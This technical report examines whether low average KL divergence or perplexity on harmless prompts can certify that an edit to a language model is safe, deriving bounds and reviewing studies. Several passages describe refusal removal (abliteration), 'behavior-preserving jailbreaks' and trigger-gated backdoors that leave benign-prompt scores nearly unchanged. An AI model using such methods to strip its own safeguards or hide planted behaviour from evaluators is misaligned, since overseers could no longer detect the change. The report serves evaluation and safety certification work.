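# Can Average Divergence on Benign Prompts Certify That a Model Edit Is Safe?

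## What is being scored, and what a safety certificate would have to say

A model edit is any change to a language model's weights after training. People edit models to correct an outdated fact, stop a model refusing requests, remove a body of knowledge, or shrink the model to run on cheaper hardware. They then have to show that the edit did not change the rest of the model's behaviour. As evidence, they usually run the original and edited models on a sample of ordinary, harmless prompts (benign prompts) and report how far apart the output probabilities are on average, most often as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and sometimes as a change in perplexity.

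A developer edits a chat model and measures a mean KL divergence of 0.01 nats on 100 harmless prompts. This is a very good score by the conventions of the field. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), which compares four tools for removing refusals, counts anything below 0.1 as excellent preservation. An evaluator who has to decide whether the developer may release the model needs to know which probabilities went into the 0.01, and she needs a definite statement of safety to compare it with.

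### Tokens, responses and edits

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the text it has written so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A program then picks a token, either at random according to these probabilities (sampling) or by taking the most likely one (greedy decoding), adds it to the text and repeats until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*). For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the last of them the end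 marker, has probability 0.36. So for each prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over every possible response, and almost all of those responses have tiny probabilities.

An edit replaces one such distribution, written p, with another, written q, for every prompt at once. The main kinds of edit differ in what they mean to change:

- A knowledge edit revises particular facts without retraining the model. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, locate the layers that seem to store a fact and adjust the weights there.
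- Refusal removal, also known as abliteration, finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and alters the weights so that the model can no longer express it.
- Unlearning aims to make a model lose specified knowledge, such as the text of a copyrighted book or a dangerous procedure.
- Compression makes the model cheaper to run. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, and pruning removes weights altogether.

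Compression is not meant to change behaviour, so any difference between p and q counts against it. The other kinds of edit are all meant to change behaviour on some target, so a large difference there is intended. Their developers therefore measure the score on prompts that the edit should not affect.

### KL divergence, total variation and perplexity

For two distributions over the next token, the KL divergence is

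KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, with p supplying the weights. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero when the distributions coincide and positive otherwise. It is also lopsided: forward KL, KL(p‖q), averages over the original model's outputs, while reverse KL, KL(q‖p), averages over the edited model's outputs, and the two can differ a good deal.

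Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any set of outputs. It equals ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)| and runs from 0 to 1. Perplexity is computed from only one model and a fixed text. It is the exponential of the model's average negative log-probability per token, so a model that assigned every token in the text a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

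A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show how these measures come apart.

| Next token | Original model, p | Edited model, q |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| No | 0.099 | 0.050 |
| Maybe | 0.001 | 0.050 |

Forward KL is 0.064 nats, reverse KL is 0.161 nats, and total variation is 0.049. The edit made "Maybe" fifty times more likely. That token contributes only −0.004 nats to forward KL, because forward KL weights tokens by their probability under the original model, which rarely produced it. It contributes +0.196 nats to reverse KL, more than the 0.161 total. Anyone worried about outputs that the original model almost never gave therefore has reason to check which direction a report used.

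Perplexity depends on the text being scored. If the next token is "Yes", both models have a perplexity of 1.11, so the edit doesn't change the score. If the next token is "Maybe", the original model's perplexity is 1,000 and the edited model's is 20, which would look like an improvement.

### Who reports such scores, and for what

Knowledge-editing papers use these scores to measure locality, the extent to which an edit leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) defines locality as the share of token positions on unrelated prompts where the model's top choice is the same before and after the edit. It also reports KL divergences to show how far the full distributions have shifted. Perplexity is used to measure locality too, though it can be less sensitive than KL divergence. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that after MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, perplexity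 on Wikipedia text stayed close to the original, while KL divergence still showed a shift.

In work on model compression, *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that volunteers and companies have published hundreds of quantized versions of a single open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Running a full set of benchmarks on each is expensive, so people choosing between them use KL divergence or perplexity against the uncompressed model instead. Automated searches also use KL divergence. *QDA* (2026), a system in which AI agents design quantization schemes, ranks its candidates by KL and needs only minutes for each. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) observes that this literature treats divergence as a property of the compressed model, averaged over a benchmark and used to judge the compression method.

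Comparisons of refusal-removal edits report the score alongside a refusal count. Young treats KL divergence on harmless prompts as a measure of collateral damage. It ranged from 0.043 to 1.646 nats across the eight models edited with one tool, Heretic.

Nearly all of this work uses the score as a proxy for preserved capability, and researchers are often cautious even about that. *CANS* (2026), which presents a method for rescaling individual neurons, calls stability of the output distribution a proxy for capability and disclaims any guarantee. Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, warns that KL and perplexity do not replace a thorough evaluation of behaviour. Nikolić and colleagues found that KL did not predict benchmark rankings at all among the quantized models closest to the original, which are the ones most users would choose from.

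These sources do not infer safety from a low divergence score. For refusal removal, a low score on harmless prompts can even be part of the description of a successful attack. *Bait-and-Recover* (2026), a paper on defending models against such edits, uses KL of at most 0.10 as its scale for preserved behaviour, and calls the result a "behavior-preserving jailbreak" if an attacker can remove most refusals within that limit.

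### Several scores under one name

"Mean KL of 0.01" can refer to at least three quantities. The first-token score compares the two models only at the first token after the prompt. Young measures this score, in the forward direction, on 100 harmless instructions, and the developer's 0.01 in the opening case is also a first-token score. The per-token average is the mean divergence between the models over many positions in a text. The whole-response divergence compares the models' distributions over complete responses, which is closest to what a user sees.

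Whole-response KL is the expected sum of the per-token divergences along responses that the original model writes. No term in the sum is negative, so the first-token score is a lower bound on it. If the developer's 0.01 were instead a per-token average over the original model's sampled responses, and those responses averaged 300 tokens, the whole-response divergence would be about 3 nats. The same 0.01 could therefore describe two very different edits, depending on which score it is.

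Nobody can compute whole-response KL exactly for two neural language models, because the sum runs over infinitely many possible strings. A simple way to estimate it is to sample responses from the original model and average the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. This estimate is right on average, but it is noisy and can be negative. Amini and colleagues instead compute the exact per-token divergence at each position of the sampled responses and add these up, and they prove that the variance of their estimate is never higher than that of the simple one.

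The text the models read also matters. In most reports, both models read the same fixed text (a procedure called teacher forcing), and the evaluator compares their predictions at each position. The text may be the original model's own output or something people wrote. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) tested 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models on both kinds of text. In solutions to school mathematics problems, most tokens are nearly certain and the divergence is concentrated in a few, whereas in natural text it is more spread out. As a result, the same KL corresponded to different numbers of changed top choices. When two copies came from different models and were tested on different texts, the copy with the lower KL had changed more top choices in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 0.2% when the model and text were the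 same.

The edited model wrote neither sort of text. After release, users will read what it writes, and one early departure from the original model's output can lead to passages the original would never have produced. Felicio says that position-by-position statistics do not show how changed decisions compound in free generation.

Divergence can also differ between positions within one text. Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with their method and then measured forward KL on unrelated prompts. It averaged 0.135 nats over the positions inside the prompt and 1.126 nats, about eight times as much, over the positions where the model had to predict the answer.

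| Work | Edit | Where the models are compared | Text | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Refusal removal | First token after the prompt | Harmless instructions | Forward |
| Cristofano | Refusal removal | First token after the context | Wikipedia passages | Reverse |
| Jeong and colleagues | Knowledge edit | Per token, prompt and answer apart | Prompts with reference answers | Forward |
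| Nikolić and colleagues | Compression | Per token (main score) | Wikipedia passages | Forward |
| Felicio | Compression | Per token | Original model's greedy output, or Wikipedia passages | Forward |

Young and Cristofano both report a first-token KL for refusal removal, but their numbers are not comparable because they compute the KL on different text and in opposite directions.

Two computational details can lower the measured KL further. First, to save memory, many evaluators keep only the original model's most likely tokens and merge the rest into one bucket. *QDA* notes that merging can only lower the KL. The difference was tiny on Felicio's compressed models (the full-vocabulary value was a median 1.003 times the truncated one), but an edit that only moved probability between tokens inside the bucket would add nothing to the truncated score. Second, rounding can distort the result.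 *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the KL functions in PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library, lose accuracy when two distributions are close, which is the situation an edit report describes. For one 8-bit copy of a small Qwen model, the library's usual function understated the mean KL by 19% and gave negative values for 30% of the tokens. With one common setting, it returned exactly zero. Computing the divergence directly from the logits removed the error.

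### What a certificate has to name

Even if the evaluator trusts the 0.01, it is only a distance between two models, and a release decision needs a claim about a failure. A safety certificate is a statement, made with a given confidence, that the probability of a specific failure is below a given limit on a given distribution of inputs. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language-model systems, uses claims of this form, such as that a response is safe with probability at least 0.99 on a distribution of prompts that tend to elicit harm. To test such a claim, the tester draws prompts independently from that distribution, counts the safe responses, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a range for the true probability that is valid at the chosen confidence for any sample size.

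Each part of the statement takes some work to pin down.

Harmful responses can be counted only if a fixed procedure, called the judge, labels each response. Young labelled responses as refusals if they contained marker phrases such as "sorry" or "illegal". This method classed 72.2% of 900 responses as non-refusals, while a trained classifier classed 95.7% as non-refusals. Most of the gap came from answers that included a disclaimer and then complied. A certificate that didn't name the judge could mean either figure. The definition of harm also has to include how tokens are picked. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the probability of harm for a prompt through the model, the decoding procedure and the judge together, and gives separate intervals for the same prompt and model at two temperatures (temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the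 token probabilities before sampling).

A safety certificate has to specify the input distribution it covers, because a sample supports conclusions only about the population it came from. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which certifies the error rate of a safety judge, requires the test prompts and the prompts in later use to come from the same distribution, and requires a new computation if that distribution changes in deployment. The certifier can include adversarial prompts and long conversations in the distribution, but a sample of a hundred harmless instructions contains neither. When a model's weights are published online, no one can control what prompts users send, so the evaluator has to choose a distribution and explain why it is relevant.

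When a developer picks the best of many candidates by their scores on a sample of prompts, the winner's score on that sample overstates how good it is. The Heretic tool that Young tested, for example, runs 50 trials per model to search for settings that give both few refusals and a low KL. The guarantee for judges is designed to hold for every candidate at once, so it still applies after such a choice. An ordinary test of one model doesn't account for the selection, so it needs prompts that weren't used to make it.

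A safety certificate has to state what probability of failure is acceptable and whether it is measured per prompt, per conversation or per some other unit. One failure in 10,000 conversations means 100 failures a day for a service with a million daily conversations. *BEAVER* (2025) is a tool that bounds the probability that a model's response to one prompt obeys a given rule. The user must set a risk threshold, and the tool labels the prompt risky if the probability of obeying falls below it.

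At 95% **confidence**, the testing procedure would issue a false certificate at most one time in twenty. This limit accounts for chance in sampling, but not for a judge that mislabels responses or a distribution that doesn't match real use. *BEAVER* computes its bounds from the model's probabilities instead of a random sample, so they hold with certainty for the given prompt.

An evaluator may want to know that the edited model rarely fails, or only that it fails no more often than the original. If harmful responses rise from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the edited model passes an absolute limit of 1 in 100 but fails a rule that allows no increase. KL divergence measures only how far the edited model's output distribution has moved from the original's, so a perfect copy of a dangerous model scores zero. The size of the change also doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. Felicio found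 two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B with the same divergence of 0.10 nats, one of which had lost 33.3 points of accuracy on school mathematics while the other had gained 4.8.

For the opening case, a full statement might be: "On prompts drawn at random from last month's traffic, with sampling at temperature 1, the probability that the edited model gives a response that a specified classifier labels as usable weapons instructions is below 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence." The developer's report contains a set of prompts and a distance but doesn't specify a failure, so the developer can't yet state a limit on the probability of failure or a confidence level for that limit.

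### Rare inputs, rare outputs and hidden changes

The weapons statement limits an overall rate, but two different faults can produce the same rate. With a rare input, one prompt in 10,000 contains an unusual phrase, and the edited model fails on that prompt every time. With a rare output, every prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a bad response. Only someone who knows the phrase can exploit the first fault, and it works every time. Anyone can exploit the second by repeating a question, since asking it 10,000 times gives a 63% chance of at least one bad response.

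Rare inputs and rare outputs also affect the score differently. A mean KL on 100 benign prompts will most likely include no instance of the rare input, in which case the fault adds nothing to the average. A rare output does affect the average if the evaluator compares full distributions at the positions where it would begin, because the model's probabilities can be read there even when sampling never produces the token. It gets very little weight, however, as "Maybe" did in the forward direction. Tests also differ in whether they look for rare inputs or rare outputs. *BEAVER* and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* take one prompt as given and study its low-probability responses, which ordinary sampling seldom produces, but they don't address which prompts to worry about.

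Most unwanted changes are accidents. For example, editing a footballer's club in a model's memory often also changes his nationality, which should stay the same. Huang and colleagues tested five editing methods on a six-billion-parameter model and found that edits disturbed, on average, 64.74% of the neighbouring facts that should have survived. These accidents cluster around the edit, so an evaluator knows where to look for them.

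Someone who wants to hide a change can choose which prompts reveal it, and will avoid those the evaluator is likely to use. *SAFETYEDIT* (2026), a study of behaviours planted behind a trigger, reports that its edits changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by at most 0.3 percentage points when the trigger was absent. A certificate therefore has to state whether it assumes that the editor was trying to keep all other behaviour unchanged.

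## Working out what a low average score implies

Suppose the developer's 0.01 is the strongest version of the score, a forward KL divergence over whole responses, averaged over the full distribution of benign prompts rather than a sample of a hundred. Information theory then sets exact but loose limits on how differently the edited model can behave. An edit with this score can still add a new behaviour to one prompt in 230, or raise the rate of a harmful response from one in a million to one in a hundred. The weaker versions of the score, which most reports use, allow much larger changes.

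### From a distance between models to one behaviour

KL divergence compares the probabilities two models give to all possible responses, while an evaluator wants to know about one kind of response, such as usable weapons instructions. A judge labels each response yes or no according to whether it is of that kind. By the data-processing inequality, this labeling can't increase the divergence, so the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of labels is at most the KL divergence between their distributions of responses.

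Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, prove the inequality by computing one quantity in two ways. Here, that quantity is the divergence between the two models when each response is paired with its verdict. The judge treats both models' responses alike, so this divergence equals the divergence between the responses alone. It also equals the divergence between the verdicts plus the divergence between the responses once the verdict is known. The second part of that sum is never negative, so the divergence between the verdicts can't exceed the divergence between the responses.

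Write a for the probability that the original model's response gets a yes, and b for the same probability under the edited model. The KL divergence between the two verdicts, known as the binary KL, is

d(a‖b) = a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For any behaviour, d(a‖b) is at most the forward KL and d(b‖a) is at most the reverse KL. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a set of lecture notes, gets this in one line by applying data processing to a yes/no variable. The bound also holds for a judge that makes mistakes or answers partly at random, although it then limits the rate of yes verdicts and not the rate of real harm.

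### How many prompts can have changed

If the original model never shows some behaviour on a prompt (a = 0) and the edited model shows it with probability 0.9 (b = 0.9), the binary KL reduces to −ln(1 − b) = −ln(0.1) ≈ 2.30 nats. The forward KL on that prompt is therefore at least 2.30 nats.

Because KL is never negative, no other prompt can offset this in the average. If the mean over all prompts is 0.01, then at most 0.01/2.30 = 0.43% of prompts, or about 1 in 230, can have changed at least this much. This follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average.

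An edit can reach the limit exactly. One such edit leaves the model unchanged on all but 0.43% of prompts. On those, the edited model produces the new behaviour 90% of the time and answers as the original would the other 10%. The forward KL is then 2.30 nats on the changed prompts and zero elsewhere, so the mean is 0.01, and no analysis of that score alone could rule this edit out.

The same calculation works for other probabilities:

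| Probability of the new behaviour on an affected prompt | Least forward KL on that prompt (nats) | Largest share of prompts affected | Resulting overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 99.5% | 0.995% |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 9.5% | 0.95% |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.44% | 0.72% |
| 0.9 | 2.303 | 0.43% | 0.39% |
| 0.99 | 4.605 | 0.22% | 0.21% |

The top row describes a rare output, and the bottom row is close to describing a rare input. A mean of 0.01 is consistent with either one. Every overall rate in the table is 20 to 100 times the weapons certificate's limit of 1 in 10,000.

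Making a behaviour more reliable increases the KL surprisingly little. Raising its probability on a prompt from 90% to 99% only doubles the KL there. A behaviour that appears 999,999 times in a million gives a KL of 13.8 nats, so it could still affect 1 prompt in 1,380 with a mean of 0.01 nats. A fault confined to 1 prompt in 10,000, with probability 0.9 there, would add just 0.00023 nats to the mean, leaving 98% of the 0.01 for harmless drift.

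### How far an overall rate can move

A certificate usually limits a rate averaged over prompts, so the evaluator also needs a bound on averages. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) shows that the binary KL between two average rates is at most the average KL. This follows from data processing on each prompt and the convexity of KL, which means that the divergence between two mixtures is at most the average divergence between their paired components. The bound allows a different event for each prompt, which matters here because "a wrong answer", for instance, means a different set of strings for every question.

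The best-known way to turn KL into a change in probability is Pinsker's inequality:

total variation ≤ √(KL/2).

Pinsker's inequality implies that no event's probability on a single prompt can change by more than √(KL/2). Pinsker's own version had a worse constant, and Canonne (2022) credits Kullback, Csiszár and Kemperman with independently finding the best one. Because the square root is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of √(KL/2) over prompts is at most the square root of the average of KL/2. If the mean KL is 0.01, the overall probability of any event can therefore change by at most √0.005 ≈ 0.07, or about seven percentage points.

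For common events, this bound is nearly as tight as possible. A behaviour with a rate of 50% under the original could reach 57.0% at a forward KL of 0.01, almost the full seven-point increase the bound allows. The bound is much too loose for rare events because of a step in Polyanskiy and Wu's proof. They write the binary KL as an integral with t(1 − t) in the denominator, where t runs between the two probabilities, and then replace t(1 − t) with its largest value, ¼. This is accurate when t is near one half, but when t is near zero, t(1 − t) is too, and the replacement leaves out most of the divergence.

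A refinement keeps more of it. For an event whose probability rises from a to b, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives

d(a‖b) ≥ (a − b)²/(2b).

If a is almost zero, this implies that b is at most about twice the KL, or 2% for the developer's score. Solving d(a‖b) = 0.01 numerically for b gives the exact limit. For an event that the original model produces once in a million responses, the limit is 1.00%, a ten-thousandfold increase. If the 0.01 is a reverse KL, the equation is d(b‖a) = 0.01, and the limit is 0.16%.

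| Rate under the original model | Limit from Pinsker | Exact limit, forward KL = 0.01 | Exact limit, reverse KL = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 7.1% | 1.00% | 0.16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.1% | 1.05% | 0.38% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 2 | 57.1% | 57.0% | 57.1% |

If the original model almost never showed a behaviour, the forward limit hardly depends on how rare that behaviour was. Any starting rate from zero to one in a million gives a limit of about 1%. As a rule of thumb, a small forward KL of k nats allows a new behaviour in up to a fraction k of responses.

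### Why the direction matters

As with the "Maybe" token earlier, forward KL gives almost no weight to a response that the original model rarely produced. If the edited model produces it more often, forward KL rises only because the ordinary responses lose probability. A 1% loss adds about 0.01 nats, however outlandish the response is.

Reverse KL takes the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become and weights it by the response's frequency after the edit. Raising a response from one in a million to 1% gives a reverse KL of 0.082 nats, eight times the forward KL. Raising a behaviour from one in a million to 0.9 on a prompt gives 12.1 nats, so a mean reverse KL of 0.01 would allow this on at most 1 prompt in 1,200, compared with 1 in 230 for the same mean forward KL.

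The gap can be far larger for a specific string. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used an automated search to find token sequences that a reward model (a network trained to score responses) rated highly. One such sequence had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat. They calculate that a model which wrote it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved like Llama 2-chat, would have a KL of 13.35 nats from Llama 2-chat, which this report calls reverse KL. The forward KL of the same model is −ln(0.99), or about 0.01 nats. A model that printed a particular string of gibberish in 1% of its responses would therefore get the developer's excellent score on forward KL but a terrible one on reverse KL.

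Reverse KL, by contrast, can miss behavior that the edit removes. Suppose the original model added a safety warning to just under 1% of its responses, and the edit removed the warning completely. Reverse KL could be as low as 0.01, because it is averaged over the edited model's outputs, which never include the warning. Forward KL would be infinite, because the edited model gives zero probability to something the original does. In practice, softmax never assigns exactly zero, so forward KL would be large but finite. Reverse KL is therefore more useful to an evaluator worried about new harmful outputs, and forward KL to one worried about losing refusals or warnings.

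### Longer responses and first-token scores

So far, 0.01 has been the KL for the whole response. If it is instead a per-token average, the whole-response KL is 0.01 times the average response length, because the per-token divergences add up. Polyanskiy and Wu prove this chain rule for any sequence of random variables by factoring each joint probability into conditional ones, so the logarithm of the product becomes a sum.

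A per-token score of 0.001 nats, a tenth of the developer's, gives a whole-response KL of 0.5 nats for a 500-token response. Pinsker's inequality allows the probability of an event to shift by up to √0.25 = 0.5. If the original model never showed a behaviour, the exact calculation allows the edited model to show it in up to 39% of responses. Keeping the whole-response KL at 0.01 nats over 500 tokens would require a per-token average of 0.00002 nats.

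At the 3 nats worked out earlier for a per-token score of 0.01, Pinsker's inequality allows a shift of 1.22. This is useless, because no probability can move by more than 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still works at this size:

total variation ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)).

At 3 nats, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives an upper bound of 0.975 on total variation distance. *On f-Divergences* (2018) compares it with Pinsker's inequality and finds that Pinsker's is tighter up to 1.594 nats and Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter above that. A third bound, which Polyanskiy and Wu attribute to Vajda, is slightly tighter at 3 nats, giving 0.963. An evaluator can take little reassurance from any of these bounds, since at 3 nats a behaviour that the original model never showed could appear in 95% of responses.

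The chain rule requires text that the original model wrote (or, for reverse KL, text that the edited model wrote). If a developer averages the divergence over Wikipedia passages and multiplies by the length of a typical response, the result isn't a whole-response KL for either model's responses. The edited model might differ from the original only after an opening that is common in chat responses but never appears in an encyclopedia.

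An edit could also put the entire 0.5-nat total at a single position, such as the word where the model agrees to or declines a request, and leave the other 499 positions unchanged.

A first-token score can't be converted this way. Suppose both models begin every reply with "I", but on a certain request the original continues with "can't help with that" and the edited model continues with "can help with that". The first-token KL is zero, while the whole-response KL can be arbitrarily large. The score is only a lower bound on the whole-response divergence, so it can't limit how much the rest of the response differs. The developer's actual score of 0.01 limits how much more or less often the edited model opens with "Sorry" on the tested prompts. It doesn't limit how often the model gives weapons instructions, which take many tokens to write.

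### Why a change in perplexity says even less

The limits above depend on KL divergence being nonnegative on every prompt and at every position, but a change in perplexity can be negative. On a fixed text, the change in log-perplexity is the average over tokens of ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the original and edited models gave to the actual next token. This term is positive where the edited model predicted the token worse than the original did and negative where it predicted it better, so gains on some tokens cancel losses on others.

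If r is the distribution that the text came from, such as the writing of Wikipedia's editors, the expected change per token is

KL(r‖q) − KL(r‖p).

The change in perplexity measures whether the edit made the model worse at predicting the text, not how much the edit changed the model's predictions. Suppose "Yes" and "No" are equally likely to come next at some point in the text. The original model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2, and the edited model reverses them. The edited model's gain on "No" cancels its loss on "Yes", so both models have a perplexity of 2.5. Yet the KL divergence between them is 0.83 nats, and the probability of "Yes" has fallen by 60 percentage points. The same cancellation could explain why perplexity hardly changed after the MEMIT edits in *One Mask to Rule Them All*.

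The exception is text sampled from the original model. In that case r = p, so the subtracted term vanishes and the expected change in log-perplexity equals the forward KL. A developer who samples at temperature 1 and finds that perplexity rises from 10.0 to 10.1 has measured about 0.01 nats per token, and all of the limits for a per-token score apply. The measurement is noisy because the edit raises the log-probability of some tokens and lowers that of others. On text sampled from the edited model, the expected change in log-perplexity is minus the reverse KL. Perplexity therefore appears to improve after every edit, and a larger apparent improvement means the model has moved further.

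### When users send different prompts

All of these limits hold for the distribution of prompts that the developer tested. If users send prompts from another distribution, the mean KL in deployment is the test average of each prompt's KL multiplied by the ratio of the prompt's probability in deployment to its probability in the test. This mean is at most 0.01 times the largest ratio, and the limit on the share of changed prompts grows by the same factor.

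For example, suppose questions about weapons make up 1 in 1,000 test prompts and 1 in 50 deployment prompts, and the mix is otherwise the same. The largest ratio of deployment to test probability is then 20. The mean KL in deployment could be as high as 0.2 nats, and the guaranteed limit on the share of prompts that produce a new behaviour with probability 0.9 rises from 0.43% to 8.7%. When a few prompts have a very large ratio, a bound based on the mean squared ratio can be tighter. Polyanskiy and Wu use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that the deployment probability of a set of prompts is at most the square root of the product of its test probability and the mean squared ratio. In this example, that lowers the limit to 7.7%.

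Both figures are cautious. The true worst case in this example is 2.3% of deployment prompts, because the number of weapons questions is limited. But in that case the edit has changed all of them. They are so rare in the test that changing them all uses only 0.0023 of the 0.01 nats, so an evaluator who cares mainly about these questions learns nothing about them from the average.

For prompts that the test distribution never produces, the density ratio is infinite and the limit disappears. Refusal removal is the clearest example, because the edit targets harmful prompts and the score covers only harmless ones. Even a mean KL of zero on harmless prompts would be consistent with a complete change on harmful ones. An attacker who chooses the prompts creates a milder form of the same problem. If a prompt has a probability of one in a million under the test distribution, a mean of 0.01 nats allows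 a KL of 10,000 nats on that prompt.

### When some failures are far worse than others

The limits so far treat all failures alike. An evaluator may care more about expected harm, in which a catastrophic response counts for more than a rude one. If harm has no maximum, a small KL may not limit expected harm at all.

Kwa and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind about reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a model to earn a high reward while penalising its KL divergence from the starting model. The theorem applies to any numerical quantity, so severity of harm can replace reward. It assumes that severity is heavy-tailed under the original model, meaning that the probability of severity above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−sx) with s > 0. Then for any M and any ε > 0, some distribution has a mean severity above M and a KL divergence from the original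 below ε. This is a reverse KL because it averages over the new model's outputs.

The proof constructs the new distribution by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability of a severity above t to c/t, for some constant c. Outcomes above t have a severity of at least t, so they add at least c to the mean. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/T), where T is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/T) grows more slowly than t, so as t increases, the divergence approaches zero while the added harm stays at c or more, for any c.

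For example, if the probability that severity exceeds x is 1/x³ for x of at least 1, the mean severity is 1.5. Raising the probability of exceeding 100,000 from 10⁻¹⁵ to 1 in 10,000 increases the mean to 16.5, with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. If the threshold is instead a million and the new probability is 1 in 100,000, the mean rises by the same amount with a divergence of 0.0003 nats.

Kwa and colleagues show that if severity is light-tailed instead, a small KL does keep the mean close to its original value. This result depends on the direction of the KL. Giving probability c/t to outcomes above the threshold t adds at most −ln(1 − c/t) to the forward KL, however improbable those outcomes were under the original model. This bound goes to zero as t grows, even with a light tail. A low forward KL therefore does not limit expected harm when severity has no maximum.

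The theorem shows that dangerous distributions exist near the original, but not that edits tend to produce them. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two reward models, one of them on 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model, and found that the distributions were mostly consistent with light tails. They expect that future rewards could be heavy-tailed, because many real-world quantities are. They also point out that a model with a limited context window has finitely many possible inputs, so nothing computed from them can be strictly heavy-tailed. The result then matters when the largest values are big enough for the distribution to behave like a heavy-tailed one.

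If severity has a maximum, there is again a limit on how far its mean can rise. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the data-processing inequality holds for any score between 0 and 1 as well as for yes/no verdicts, so mean severity, measured as a fraction of the maximum, obeys the same binary KL bound as a probability. At a forward KL of 0.01, the mean could rise from one millionth of the maximum to 1% of it. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the maximum represents. If it is a loss of $1 billion, then 1% is an expected loss of $10 million per response.

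### What the score does establish

A true whole-response KL of 0.01 still limits how widespread any change can be on the tested distribution. This limit applies to every behaviour at once, including behaviours that nobody has thought of, and it requires no judge. A test that counts harmful responses covers only the kind of harm its judge can recognise.

A low average score is a good guarantee of ordinary performance. If the forward KL is 0.01 and the original model answers 90% of the tested questions correctly, the edited model must answer at least 85.2% correctly, whatever the questions are about. A developer can therefore soundly argue that an edit hasn't broken the model for typical users, provided that the score covers whole responses and the prompts resemble typical use.

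In principle, the score could even support a certificate for rare failures. Suppose separate testing shows that the original model gives usable weapons instructions at most once in a million responses on the tested prompts. A forward KL below 0.000094 nats, or a reverse KL below 0.00036 nats, would then guarantee that the edited model's rate on the same prompts stays below 1 in 10,000. The forward limit is about a hundredth of the developer's 0.01, or roughly 0.0000002 nats per token for responses of 500 tokens.

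## Checking the score against edits whose effects are known

The limits above describe the worst edit that a score allows, but most edits are probably much milder. Several researchers have measured both an average score and a change in behaviour on the same edited models, which shows how closely the two are related in practice. For compressed models, divergence predicts quite well how many token choices change on ordinary text, but it predicts the effects of those changes much less well. When an edit targets one behaviour, such as refusal, that behaviour can almost disappear while the score on harmless prompts stays low.

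### How many token choices change

Compression is the simplest case because it has no target behaviour. The 802 copies Felicio tested came from nine kinds of change, including rounding the weights, pruning them, deleting whole layers and adding random noise. The test text came from five collections: school mathematics problems, multiple-choice exam questions, a half-Portuguese mixture of the two, the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages, and human-written Wikipedia passages.

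The flip rate is the share of positions where the two models' most likely next tokens differ. If the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the original model's top choice is "Canberra" while the copy's is "Sydney", that counts as one flip. Felicio measured the flip rate under teacher forcing, where both models receive the same next token regardless of what they predicted, so one flip can't cause another.

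For each combination of model and text, the flip rate grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, up to about 0.25 nats per token. To see why, suppose compression changes the logits by small amounts proportional to ε. The gap between the two leading tokens then changes in proportion to ε, and so does the number of positions where the second token overtakes the first. KL is smooth and has its minimum, zero, when the models agree, so it grows as ε² for small changes. The flip rate therefore grows as √KL.

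A large improvement in KL can therefore come with only a modest improvement in decisions. In a family of models whose developer had trained them to tolerate quantization, KL was 29% to 57% of the level under ordinary quantization, while the flip rate was 55% to 77% of the level under ordinary quantization.

Felicio converted √KL into a flip rate with a multiplier that ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across 54 combinations of model and text. A per-token KL of 0.01 could therefore mean that 1.3% to 5.7% of top choices changed, or 4 to 17 tokens in a 300-token response.

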